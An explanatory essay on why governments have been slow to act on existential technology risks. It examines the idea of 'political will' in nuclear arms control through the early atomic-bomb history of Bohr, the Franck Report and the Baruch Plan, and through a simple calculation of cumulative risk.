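# Why World Leaders Have Been Slow to Act on Existential Technology Risks: Political Will in Arms Control

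## What does "political will" mean in arms control?

Arms control is the attempt by states to limit their weapons, either by agreement or by each holding back as long as the others do. The limits can cover the number and types of weapons a state builds, whether it tests them and how it may use them. Most of the history concerns nuclear weapons. Scientists began warning governments about them in 1939, before anyone had built one. The governments that went on to build them have accepted few limits, usually late, and several of those limits did not last. Some researchers and officials now give similar warnings about artificial intelligence. Diplomats and campaigners often blame a lack of political will for how little came of the warnings about nuclear weapons. Testing that explanation requires a definition of political will.

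### The basic terms

An existential risk is a danger that could kill all or most of humanity, or permanently ruin its future. A large nuclear war is the oldest man-made candidate, followed by engineered diseases and advanced AI. People disagree about whether a nuclear war would be that bad, but a war that killed hundreds of millions would be reason enough to want arms limits even if humanity recovered.

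Disarmament is narrower than arms control and means reducing a class of weapons to zero, or taking steps meant to lead there. The Biological Weapons Convention is a disarmament treaty because it forbids a whole class of weapon. New START, the 2010 treaty that capped US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, was arms control because both countries kept large arsenals under it.

The difference matters because of deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. A government that relies on deterrence thinks its own weapons keep it safe, so it can consistently want to limit both sides' warheads while never wanting to reach zero. John Holum, then a senior American arms control official, said in 2000 that the United States limits weapons when doing so serves its own security, not as a favour to others, in remarks published by the State Department's International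 Information Programs.

A treaty can fail at any of several stages. Governments negotiate a text and then sign it, which signals intent but usually does not yet bind the state. It becomes binding through ratification, a domestic approval that often lies with a legislature. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which would forbid all nuclear explosions, stalled at this stage. The Nautilus Institute's *Nonproliferation and Arms Control* recounts that the US Senate withheld its consent and that several other states whose participation the treaty requires had not even signed. The treaty has still not entered into force. The US Senate approved START II, a US-Russian agreement on long-range weapons, in 1996, but the Russian parliament did not approve it until 2000. Russia attached conditions even then, and the treaty never took effect.

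Once a treaty is in force, the parties check one another's compliance. This verification can involve satellites, seismometers, exchanges of data or inspectors on the ground. Some treaties expire on a set date, as New START did in February 2026, with nothing to replace it. Others have no end date but let members leave. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland began withdrawing from the treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines, as Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* reported.

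### Have leaders really been slow?

The warhead count is the obvious figure to check. The numbers below come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running estimate by the Federation of American Scientists that now extends to the start of 2026.

| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| All nuclear warheads, 1986 (the peak) | about 70,300 |
| All nuclear warheads, start of 2026 | about 12,187 |
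| Warheads in military stockpiles, start of 2026 | about 9,745 |
| Retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, start of 2026 | about 2,440 |
| States with nuclear weapons | 9 |
| US and Russian share of all warheads | about 86% |

The number of nuclear warheads fell by 83 percent in forty years, but most of that fall happened in the 1990s. The total is still shrinking only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads that their armed forces had already retired. The number that militaries could use is rising. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), put the rise over 2025 at roughly 130 warheads, though part of that reflects a revised estimate of Russia's forces rather than new weapons. They think warheads may soon be added faster than old ones are dismantled. According to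 the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026), 2025 was the ninth year in a row in which the usable number grew.

These sources agree closely, but largely because the same small group of analysts produced them. Most nuclear-armed states publish almost nothing about their stockpiles, so the figures for individual countries could be far off. The broad pattern of a steep fall, then a slow one, then growth in usable weapons is much more reliable than any single number.

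Wilfred Wan, who directs SIPRI's programme on weapons of mass destruction, lists the main surviving limits in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026). They are the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts the spread of nuclear weapons to further states, and the conventions that ban biological and chemical weapons. All are under strain. Both government and opposition forces used chemical weapons in the Syrian civil war, for example, and investigators and the UN Security Council failed to hold the guilty parties to account promptly. The informal halt to nuclear testing also looks shakier, because in late 2025 the United States signalled that it meant to resume tests and Russia said it would follow. Since New START expired, no treaty has capped the two largest nuclear arsenals.

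Leaders have sometimes acted on arms control. The nuclear-armed states made most of their cuts in a single decade, but they have agreed few new limits since and have let important old ones lapse. This record is easier to criticize because they still endorse the goal of elimination. The Hiroshima Report, which Hiroshima for Peace publishes, noted that no country openly opposed a world without nuclear weapons in 2021. In October of that year, France told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that the P5 (the five nuclear-armed members of the NPT: the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) supported it as their ultimate goal.

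### A label for every failure

For decades, UN officials have described the gap between disarmament goals and states' conduct as a lack of political will. Jayantha Dhanapala, a Sri Lankan diplomat who headed the UN's disarmament department, said at Stanford University in January 2000 that he hoped the year's meetings would "rekindle some of the political will" to pursue disarmament seriously (Dhanapala, 2000, *The Prospects for Global Nuclear Disarmament*). The UN disarmament office's *High Representative Statements (2000)* lists his April conference talk in New Mexico as "Arms Control and Multilateralism: The Problem of Political Will". Ten days after that talk, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan opened that year's NPT conference by saying that the machinery of disarmament had begun to rust. He blamed an "apparent lack of political will to use it" (The Washington Times, 2000).

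Diplomats have continued to use the phrase. In a 2017 debate transcribed by the United Nations, Kuwait's delegate used it to blame certain major states for the deadlock in the Conference on Disarmament, the standing negotiating body in Geneva. Harold Agyeman, the Ghanaian ambassador who chaired preparations for the 2026 NPT conference, said in 2025 that its success would depend on members' political will, according to Global Issues' *Agenda for Nuclear Non-Proliferation Review Conference Still Unclear* (2025).

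Explaining failure by a lack of political will can easily become circular. The two states are said not to have signed because they lacked the will, and the only evidence that they lacked it is that they did not sign. Such an explanation fits every failure, can never be proved wrong, and gives no hint about what to do next. Linn Hammergren, writing for the US aid agency in 1998, called political will "the slipperiest concept in the policy lexicon" and added that people never define it except by its absence. Post, Raile and Raile quote her at the start of *Defining Political Will* (2010), which attempts a better definition. They also point out that the vagueness survives because a politician who has to account for a failure can blame it on some distant party's lack of will without naming anyone.

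One response is to stop relying on the term. In *Understanding change as politics not political will*, a British government guidance note for people who run aid programmes, Pedley (2024) advises asking whether one has identified the right person or agency to make the change, what would motivate them, and what constrains them. Many apparent failures of will then turn out to be collective action problems, in which several parties must act together but each can leave the work to the others, or all agree to act but cannot settle the timing and details.

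One of Pedley's cases comes from a district in central Ghana where many teachers were not turning up to work. The head of the district government did little about it, although he was building classrooms and teachers' housing. He was competing with the sitting member of parliament for their party's nomination, and he judged that buildings would help him more than supervision that nobody could see. In another district of the same province, with little such rivalry, officials from the same party worked together and far fewer teachers were absent. Urging the first man to show more will would not have addressed the rivalry behind his choice.

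Pedley accepts that political will remains relevant and says only that it does not explain everything. His evidence comes mostly from development programmes, though, and he does not discuss weapons. An aid donor and a ministry of education want roughly the same thing, but two nuclear rivals may not.

### The four-part definition

Post and colleagues keep the term "political will" but break it into parts. Their short definition is the extent of committed support among key decision makers for a particular solution to a particular problem. Political will belongs to a group, so one leader's private conviction doesn't count unless that leader can impose it on everyone else. It is also specific to a solution, so a government can have plenty of political will to limit the number of missiles and none to abolish them.

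The longer version has four parts, and for each one Post and colleagues give signs that an observer can look for before the outcome is known.

| Part | Signs to look for in advance |
|---|---|
| Enough decision makers | Which institutions and factions must approve, carry out and enforce the policy, and which of them could block it |
| A common understanding of the problem | Leaders describe the problem in similar words; senior people discuss it, and often; it has a place on the official agenda |
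| Commitment | What leaders stand to gain or lose; the analysts and other resources they assign; public promises that would be embarrassing to break; what their key supporters want |
| A solution they see as workable | Leaders describe the remedy in similar words; it comes with money, staff and penalties for violations; it is not a known stopgap or a diversion |

"Enough" decision makers means everyone who must actively consent to the policy, plus everyone who could stop it and must be persuaded not to. Political scientists use the term "veto player" for a person or body that can stop a decision by refusing to agree to it. Democracies tend to have many, in legislatures, courts and coalition parties. Dictatorships also have veto players, but they are harder to spot. Post and colleagues think political will depends on one man's intentions alone only in the extreme case of an autocrat who controls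 the army. In most other undemocratic states, big changes still need several people to at least acquiesce, perhaps including generals or clerics who hold no formal office.

Commitment is the central part of political will and the hardest to establish. Post and colleagues concede that outsiders often cannot find out what a leader intends, which is why they use indirect signs of commitment. Budgets and the wishes of a leader's backers can be better evidence than speeches. For example, the British government planned to reduce its stockpile to no more than 180 warheads by the mid-2020s. As Kristensen and colleagues note, the reduction apparently never happened, and in 2021 the government announced a higher ceiling of 260.

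The requirement of a workable solution excludes sham support. Politicians sometimes create an agency and then underfund it, or study a question until people forget about it. Post and colleagues argue that without this requirement, an observer would count such manoeuvres as political will.

### One unsigned treaty, four possible causes

Norland and Sudmark are two invented nuclear-armed states. Norland is a democracy where treaties need 67 of the senate's 100 votes. Sudmark has a single ruler who depends on the support of his generals. Their diplomats have drafted a ban on all nuclear explosions, and both leaders have praised it in public, but nobody signs it on the agreed day. Newspapers in both capitals blame a lack of political will.

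Perhaps Norland's president and 64 senators want the treaty, but it is three votes short of passing. The president holds back because a public defeat in the Senate would be worse than having no treaty. The president might win the three votes by funding a laboratory that can keep old warheads reliable without testing, or might wait for an election. Sending the president another petition about the horrors of nuclear war would not help, because the president already agrees with it.

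Suppose instead that the votes are there, but the two governments want to solve different problems. Norland's leaders worry about radioactive fallout, while Sudmark's worry that Norland's tests are giving it better warheads. Moving all tests underground would satisfy Norland but do nothing for Sudmark, so the talks collapse over which explosions the treaty should cover. More pressure to sign would not help much. The two sides first need to agree on what they are trying to prevent, probably through a joint scientific study.

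A third possibility is that everyone understands the problem in the same way and Sudmark's ruler is not serious. Praising the ban wins him friends abroad, but his generals want testing to continue. He has given his negotiators no authority to settle anything, the budget has no money for monitoring stations, and crews are still drilling new test shafts. The remedy is to change his incentives, for instance by offering the generals something they value more than tests, or by getting him to commit to a public deadline that would be humiliating to miss. The newspapers' complaint is more or less right only in this case.

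Finally, both leaders may be sincere and have enough support at home, but their scientists tell them that distant instruments cannot reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. Norland wants inspectors on the ground, but Sudmark will not allow them near its missile bases. The remedies are technical and legal. The two countries could place seismometers on each other's territory, agree to a fixed number of inspections each year, or sign a more modest treaty that bans only explosions large enough to detect. Shaming the leaders would not help, and it would do harm if it pushed them into a treaty that neither trusted.

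An observer could have told these cases apart before the signing day by counting supportive senators, comparing speeches, reading budgets and talking to seismologists. This keeps the definition from being circular, because a diagnosis made in advance can turn out to be wrong. If three more senators decide to support the treaty and the president still does not sign, then the Senate was not the obstacle, or at least not the only one.

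In real cases, several defects can be present together, and the situation can change in a day. Post and colleagues tried their scheme on the American health-care reform of 2009 and 2010. The Democrats had the 60 Senate votes they needed to end debate until they lost a special election in Massachusetts and had to find another route. Military base closures are an example of a remedy that suited the defect. In the 1980s American politicians broadly agreed that the country had too many bases, but each base had local representatives who would fight to save it. Congress set up a commission to draw up a single list of closures, which the president and Congress could accept or reject only as a whole. Bases then began to close without politicians having to become braver. Post and colleagues credit the procedure as a key reason, though not the only one.

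### Where the definition strains

Post and colleagues designed their scheme for one government at a time. A treaty needs at least two, so an analyst has to apply the four parts to each state separately and then ask whether the states agree on the problem and the solution. Even then, each government may be fully committed on condition that the other complies, but neither may be willing to go first. Pedley's collective action problems describe that situation better than any of the four parts does.

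A second difficulty is that Post and colleagues count capacity as part of will. On their definition, a state that badly wants a test ban but cannot carry it out lacks political will, which is not how most people use the term. They have a reason to include capacity, since governments often make promises they have no intention of putting resources behind. But including it makes it harder to distinguish governments that will not act from those that cannot. Pedley makes this distinction clearer by treating motivation and constraints as separate questions.

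The UN officials seem more careful than their slogan when their remarks are compared with the four parts. Dhanapala hoped to rekindle political will in his Stanford speech, but he also named specific obstacles, according to Scoop's *Obstacles remain to global nuclear disarmament, UN official warns*: nationalism, the idea of nuclear supremacy, mutual mistrust, and the inability of any verification system to guarantee perfect compliance. A government that seeks supremacy does not share the other side's view of the problem, while doubts about verification concern whether the solution would work. The term "political will" covers both obstacles, though they call for quite different efforts.

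Randy Rydell, who advised Dhanapala at the UN from 1998 (Joseph Camilleri, *Randy Rydell*, 2015), used the term even more broadly. In *A Strategic Plan for Nuclear Disarmament* (2018), he located political will on four levels: grassroots movements, coalitions of states, the nuclear-armed states themselves, and a common forum at the United Nations. Post and colleagues would not count grassroots movements, because on their account only people who can approve, carry out or enforce a policy have political will, and everyone else applies pressure. Rydell's broader definition is more useful for planning a campaign than for working out why one failed.

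Rydell also argued that political will drives both the stalemate over existing arsenals and the growing support for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. These claims fit together if one asks, as Post and colleagues would, what the will is for. The states behind the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons had enough support among themselves to adopt it, but none of them had nuclear weapons, and the nuclear-armed states have not joined. Rydell's earlier article, *The Future of Nuclear Arms*, described a world largely united on the merits of eliminating nuclear weapons but deeply divided over how to do it. In terms of the four-part definition, the world lacked an agreed solution.

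Even the agreement on the goal is partly politeness. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Abolition* (2008) argued that a world without nuclear weapons, and without American ones in particular, would be undesirable as well as unattainable, and that the United States should work against proliferation while keeping a strong deterrent. A president who agreed would refuse to sign an abolition treaty as a matter of considered policy, and opponents would have to defeat that policy by argument rather than by calling for more political will.

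## Did leaders believe the first warnings about the atomic bomb?

The simplest explanation for slow action is that leaders do not believe the warnings. The years from 1944 to 1946 are a good test of this explanation. During that time, several well-informed people warned the American and British governments that the atomic bomb would start an arms race unless the two governments approached the Soviet Union early. Most of the recipients accepted that the bomb would be enormously destructive, but fewer accepted that the American lead would be short, and fewer still that talking to Stalin would help.

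### Bohr tries to reach Churchill and Roosevelt

The physicist Niels Bohr escaped occupied Denmark in September 1943 and reached England a few weeks later, where he learned how far the Anglo-American bomb project had advanced. He joined it, but he soon cared more about what would happen after the war. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, described Bohr's efforts in lectures that The New York Review of Books published in 1964. Bohr had close friends among Soviet physicists and knew something of conditions in the Soviet Union. He was certain that, as things stood, the wartime alliance would not survive the peace, and he expected an arms race to follow.

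Bohr wanted Roosevelt, or someone with his authority, to talk to Stalin before the bomb was ready. *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) includes parts of the memorandum he prepared for Roosevelt in July 1944, in which he warned that without timely agreement on control, the weapon might become "a perpetual menace to human security" that outweighed any temporary advantage. Control would require governments to be more open about their industry and military preparations than they would normally accept. Bohr thought they might agree in return for safety from a danger this large. Talks would also let the allies judge one another's sincerity, which they could do only by discussing what each would concede.

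In a second memorandum in March 1945, he added that an offer made after a long delay would look like coercion. He also suggested that the governments could open the subject without giving away secrets, just by asking one another what they would do if the possibilities that physicists already knew in outline came true.

Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and friend of Roosevelt, presented Bohr's ideas to the president early in 1944, and Bohr took an encouraging message back to London. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, was already sympathetic, but Churchill was not. When Churchill met Bohr that May, he began arguing with his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, and Bohr had little chance to speak.

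Bohr tried to repair the damage with a letter. In *Bohr Letter to Churchill*, Bohr (1944) compared the project's scientists with alchemists, praised Anglo-American friendship and briefly mentioned a possible competition over the weapon and the problem of controlling it. He did not mention the Soviet Union or ask Churchill to do anything, so Churchill could have read the whole letter without learning what Bohr wanted. Oppenheimer knew of no reply.

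Roosevelt gave Bohr a long and friendly hearing in August. The next month, Roosevelt and Churchill met at the president's home in Hyde Park, New York, and initialled a short note, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). ("Tube alloys" was the British code name for the bomb project.) They rejected a suggestion "that the world should be informed" with the aim of international control. They agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan after "mature consideration". They also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities to ensure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

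Bohr had proposed a confidential talk with one ally, rather than informing the world. A public announcement would follow only if that talk went well and the bomb worked. Oppenheimer thought Churchill and Roosevelt had completely misunderstood Bohr. A better explanation might not have changed Churchill's answer, though, because in the summer of 1945 he still opposed telling the Russians anything. Roosevelt's position is harder to judge, because he encouraged Bohr in August 1944 and then initialed the opposite policy in September.

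### The Chicago scientists and the remark at Potsdam

Roosevelt died in April 1945, and Bohr's memoranda passed to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise him and the new president, Harry Truman, on atomic policy.

That June, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the German-born physicist James Franck, wrote what became known as the Franck Report. They argued that the United States could keep its monopoly for only a few years, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust any later agreement would need. They asked the government to demonstrate the bomb first, in a desert or on a barren island, in front of observers from many countries.

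Franck took the report to Washington, where officials told him that Stimson was away. His colleague Arthur Compton left it with an aide and pointed out in a note that it ignored the lives a quick end to the war might save. It is unclear whether Stimson ever read the report. Compton, Oppenheimer and two other scientists who advised the Interim Committee considered a demonstration but reported that they could think of none likely to end the war. They judged the idea as a way to beat Japan, but Franck's group had proposed it mainly to prevent an arms race.

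The same four advisers recommended that the government talk to its allies about the future before firmly deciding to use the bomb. On 21 June, the Interim Committee agreed that Truman should raise the matter with Stalin at the Potsdam conference in July. Part of Bohr's advice had become an official recommendation, but at Potsdam Truman reduced it to a passing remark. He left his interpreter behind to keep things casual and told Stalin that the United States had a powerful new weapon and was thinking of using it against Japan. By Truman's account, Stalin wished him luck. Truman did not mention international control, and Oppenheimer commented that this "was carrying casualness rather far".

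Leo Szilard, the Hungarian-born physicist who had helped start the American project in 1939, tried to reach the White House. Roosevelt died before Szilard could see him, and Truman's staff sent Szilard to James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state. Byrnes thought having the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to manage in Europe, but Szilard thought it would start an arms race.

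In July, Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. They sent it through official channels, where General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, held it until 1 August before passing it to Stimson's office. Truman was still abroad and never saw it. Ford (2025), in *Struggling with The Bomb*, suggests that the nuclear disarmament movement began with this petition.

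### Stimson puts the case to Truman

Stimson had far better access to the president than any of the scientists, and he had changed his mind more than once. Seeing the Red Army at Potsdam had frightened him out of approaching the Soviets, but by September he had decided that waiting to approach them was more dangerous.

In a memorandum of 11 September 1945, Stimson asked Truman to make a direct offer to Moscow, with British backing. The United States would stop work on bombs and put its existing ones under seal if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do no weapons work either. None of the three would use a bomb unless all three consented. Stimson wanted the offer to come from the United States because he thought the Soviets would not take seriously an offer from a large international assembly. He warned that Soviet suspicion would grow if the Americans negotiated with the weapon "rather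 ostentatiously on our hip".

Truman read the memorandum, went through it with Stimson and held a cabinet meeting on the subject on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office. Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, supported approaching the Soviets. James Forrestal, the navy secretary, opposed it because he did not trust them to keep a bargain. The press soon reported, inaccurately, that Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, wanted to give Russia the secret of the bomb. A year earlier, Churchill and Roosevelt had similarly mistaken Bohr's proposal to negotiate for a plan to disclose the secret.

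Truman chose a slower route, consulting Britain and Canada first. In November the three governments called for international control through the United Nations, and Byrnes took the idea to Moscow in December. According to Oppenheimer, Byrnes feared that the Soviets would press him for the bomb's design, but they showed less interest in the subject than he did. They still agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly created on 24 January 1946.

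### An owner instead of an inspector

The American government now needed a plan. Acheson chaired a committee to write one, and a panel of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a large public electricity authority, did most of the work. In March 1946, they finished the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

The consultants began with the fact that the same mines, separation plants and reactors can supply either power stations or bombs. If nations ran these plants under a promise not to make weapons, inspectors would have to guess at their intentions. The consultants therefore sorted atomic work into "safe" and "dangerous" activities. Nations could carry out safe activities under licence, including medical work with radioactive isotopes and research in small reactors. An international Atomic Development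 Authority would control uranium and thorium supplies and run every plant that made bomb material. Any nation that then opened its own separation plant would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for.

The consultants wanted to spread the Authority's plants among many countries rather than propose a punishment. If one government seized the plants on its soil, the others would have plants too and some time to respond. Information would be shared gradually, and the United States would give up its bombs at a stage to be negotiated after the report. *The Principles of Nuclear Control* (Ozga, 2001) describes this plan and its successor as an attempt at "a grand disarmament scheme".

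Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier with many friends in Congress, to present the plan. Baruch thought the consultants had been naive about enforcement. Under the version he put to the UN commission on 14 June 1946, a state that made or kept a bomb, separated bomb material or seized one of the Authority's plants would face swift and certain penalties, and no member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator.

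The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy those they had, and a committee would work out methods of control.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs plants that make bomb material | International authority | International authority | National governments |
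| Response to a violation | Early warning, then whatever other states decide | Set penalties, with no veto | Each state punishes offenders under its own law; the veto stays |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | At a later stage, left open | Once the control system is working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |

Each plan required the other side to take the larger risk first. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory to surveys and give up its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. If the arrangement collapsed, only the Americans would know how to build more. Gromyko's plan required the United States to destroy its only atomic weapons without any way to know whether someone else was building them. Inspection made agreement harder still, because it would have exposed the Soviet Union, a closed country, to its rival.

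The United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, while the talks were under way, which did not help its case. On 30 December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. In 1947 the Soviets offered periodic inspection of declared plants, which the Western members considered too weak, and in 1948 the commission reported an impasse. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

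Historians disagree about whether the American offer was sincere. Ford, a former US arms control official, sees "every sign" that the government meant the Acheson–Lilienthal proposal seriously. That is easier to believe of Acheson and Lilienthal than of everyone who had to approve the later stages. Baruch's refusal to compromise on the veto also gave Moscow an easy reason to refuse, although his plan would probably have failed anyway.

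### Macrosecuritisation and lock-in

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, used these events as one of three case studies in his doctoral thesis on why states fail to protect humanity from existential threats. A memorial page, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, reproduces the thesis's abstract.

Sears built on the theory of securitisation, which holds that an issue becomes a security matter when influential people persuade an audience that something vital is under threat and that normal rules no longer apply. The theory mostly concerned threats to states and similar groups until *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009) extended it to larger scales. Here, macrosecuritisation means getting leaders to treat something as a threat to all humanity that justifies extraordinary measures.

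No world government can declare such an emergency, so Sears argued that the outcome depends on the great powers. Their leaders face two competing accounts of the danger, one in which the weapon threatens humanity and one in which a rival who might get the weapon threatens the nation. Sears named three conditions that decide which account wins: how stable the balance of power is, how strong the domestic groups behind each account are, and what the leaders themselves believe. Macrosecuritisation fails when fear of the rival outweighs fear of the shared danger.

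All three conditions were unfavourable in 1945. The war had just destroyed two great powers and left two others facing each other across Europe. The people who argued for humanity's interests were mostly scientists without a political base, while their opponents ran the armed forces and sat in the cabinet. Byrnes saw the bomb as a bargaining advantage.

In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, Matthew Rendall (2026) asks how the bomb came to be adopted and why it then proved so hard to remove. His answer relies on the Collingridge dilemma, from David Collingridge's 1980 work on the control of technology. When a technology is new, society can still change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that it is hard to change.

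According to Rendall, leaders in 1945 did not agree that the bomb threatened humanity or that it called for extraordinary measures. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered international control seriously. By the time the danger was widely recognized, governments had built their defences around the weapon. The American stockpile grew from about nine bombs in mid-1946 to about 300 in 1950, and laboratories, air force commands and promises to allies grew with it. Walker (2020) calls the result "embeddedness" and compares it with ideas such as entrapment and path dependence. Rendall adds that the bomb also stayed because the risk in any one year seems low.

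The leaders had some reason to doubt the warnings. Nobody could have destroyed civilization with the few bombs of 1945. The existential danger came later, with hydrogen bombs and arsenals of thousands, so believing in it at first meant trusting a forecast. Bohr foresaw much more powerful bombs and alluded to them discreetly in his memoranda. But he expected bomb-making to become easier for other countries faster than it did, as Oppenheimer admitted.

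Lock-in explains the years after 1949 better than it explains the first failure. When Gromyko and Baruch spoke, the United States had a handful of bombs and the Soviet Union had none. The institutions that would later defend the weapon were small or did not yet exist, but the talks failed anyway. The idea that control was easy at the start also needs qualifying. Florian Rabitz, a political scientist at Vilnius University, argues that states find it especially hard to act collectively on new technologies, because nobody knows what the technology will be worth and some states have much more of it than others. That problem eases with time, but by then lock-in has begun. If Rabitz is right, an agreement between two governments would have been hard to reach even in 1945, when one government acting alone might have found it easy to stop.

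In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) note that people have repeatedly tried and failed to get nuclear weapons treated as a threat to all humanity. They find the existing explanations for this unconvincing, partly because these are disconnected and ad hoc. Their own explanation concerns time, since calling something an existential threat means claiming that humanity's time may run out.

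### What Stalin wanted

If distrust made international control of the bomb impossible from the start, better warnings would not have helped. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe came close to this view in a 2021 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which concluded that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have produced international control in 1945 or 1946. Ford likewise stresses that the Soviet Union was already racing to build a bomb when it rejected the Baruch Plan.

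Soviet documents and memoirs, many of them available only since around the end of the Cold War, largely support them. Spies had told Moscow about the Anglo-American project years before Potsdam, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov had led a small Soviet programme since 1943. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a crash effort. According to a second-hand account, Stalin told Kurchatov and the munitions minister that Hiroshima had destroyed the balance of power and that he wanted a bomb as soon as possible. Kurchatov's notes say that Stalin met him on 25 January 1946, the day after the United Nations created its commission, and told him to work on a grand scale and not to look for cheap methods.

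In public, however, Stalin told the British journalist Alexander Werth that September that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves and could not decide wars. This was more likely a show of calm intended for Washington than a sign of disbelief, since he was pouring scarce resources into a bomb at the time.

Stalin believed in the bomb's power, and his belief made him want one. This seriously weakens the view that leaders failed to act because they didn't believe the warnings. It weakens Sears's theory much less, because that theory concerns which danger leaders fear more and treats great-power rivalry as central. It remains unclear whether the rivalry made leaders see the bomb as a national matter, or whether the way people described the threat helped to create the rivalry. Changing the description would have achieved little in the first case but might have achieved something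 in the second.

The Soviet evidence doesn't show how an approach to Stalin in 1944 would have turned out, because nearly all the evidence on the crash programme dates from after the Americans had used the bomb and told him almost nothing. Bohr had wanted to act earlier because he expected distrust to harden. David Holloway, who studied the Soviet programme in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought Stalin would have wanted his own bomb in any case, and he was probably right. Still, an early approach would have revealed less than Churchill feared, because the Soviet government already knew the project existed.

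### How warnings got lost

The scientists depended on a few intermediaries, any one of whom could stop a message or change it. Bohr reached Roosevelt because he knew Frankfurter, but he never saw Stimson. Franck's report got as far as an aide, and Szilard's petition stayed with a general who disagreed with it. In Britain, much depended on Churchill's personal relations with his scientific advisers, as Steven Shapin notes in his London Review of Books review of Graham Farmelo's history *Churchill's Bomb*. Cherwell could see Churchill whenever he liked, but Bohr met him only once, and the meeting went badly.

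Bohr's friendships with Soviet scientists were partly why he thought an approach to the Soviets might work, but they also made him look like a security risk. In the spring of 1944, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza invited him to come and work in Russia, in a letter that reached him through the Soviet embassy in London. Bohr sent a friendly but noncommittal reply. He later suggested to Roosevelt that scientists who already knew one another might prepare the ground for talks, and Oppenheimer suspected that this suggestion harmed Bohr. The people responsible for protecting the project were less worried than the two leaders. Bush (1944), in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, reported that he and Groves saw little danger of Bohr being indiscreet about the project's more secret parts.

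Scientists also limited their own authority. When Oppenheimer and his three colleagues advised the Interim Committee in June 1945, they said they had no special competence in political and military problems. This was probably true, but officials could then easily accept their physics and ignore their views on the Soviet Union.

Secrecy did the most damage, because it excluded the people who might have caught mistakes. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science, wrote his memorandum four days after the Hyde Park meeting. Roosevelt had just discussed post-war atomic relations with Britain in front of Cherwell, without warning Bush or consulting his usual advisers. Bush feared that the president was deciding the matter without "some of the best possible minds". Even Bush was poorly informed, and had the impression that Bohr wanted to threaten Germany with the bomb, an idea that appears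 nowhere in the memoranda as Bohr later published them.

When Roosevelt died, the American officials responsible for the bomb had no authenticated copy of the Hyde Park note. Stimson had to ask the British for one, and Churchill enclosed a photograph that a trusted officer had flown out to him in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. Truman had been vice-president for almost three months without knowing what the project was for. Anyone who proposed talking to the Soviets had to persuade a tiny group used to seeing disclosure as the main danger.

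Better access would have fixed some of this, but Stimson's case suggests it might not have changed the result much. He was a trusted senior Republican who knew all the secrets and could hand the president a memorandum in person. Truman read it and let the cabinet debate it. The opponents understood that the bomb was dangerous, but they thought the Soviet Union was a good reason to keep it.

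## Do voters reward leaders for preventing a rare catastrophe?

A leader who believes a warning about nuclear weapons may still leave the problem to a successor. Nuclear war will probably not happen during that leader's term, and voters may give no credit for preventing one. Most of the direct evidence on how voters treat prevention comes from floods and storms, so applying it to nuclear war requires some care.

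### How a small yearly risk adds up

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear catastrophe is 0.5 percent every year. The chance of getting through one year safely is then 0.995, and the chance of getting through *n* years is 0.995ⁿ. The risk over *n* years is therefore 1 − 0.995ⁿ, or about 2 percent over a four-year term and about 33 percent over 80 years. Other assumptions give quite different totals.

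| Assumed yearly chance | Over 4 years | Over 80 years | Over 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 8% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 2% | 33% | 63% |
| 1% | 4% | 55% | 87% |

Suppose a president could permanently halve the 0.5 percent annual risk, but would lose much political support by doing so. The chance of catastrophe during that president's term would fall from 2 percent to 1 percent, and nobody could tell afterwards whether the measure had made any difference. Over 80 years the chance would fall from 33 percent to about 18 percent, but most of that benefit would go to people who vote in later elections. A president who cares mainly about the next election therefore has good reason to wait. The next 19 presidents have the same reason, and if all 20 wait, the chance of catastrophe over those 80 years stays at 33 percent.

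The argument depends on what the president cares about. If the war would kill 200 million people, reducing its probability by one percentage point would save two million lives on average, so a president who counted lives this way would not wait to act.

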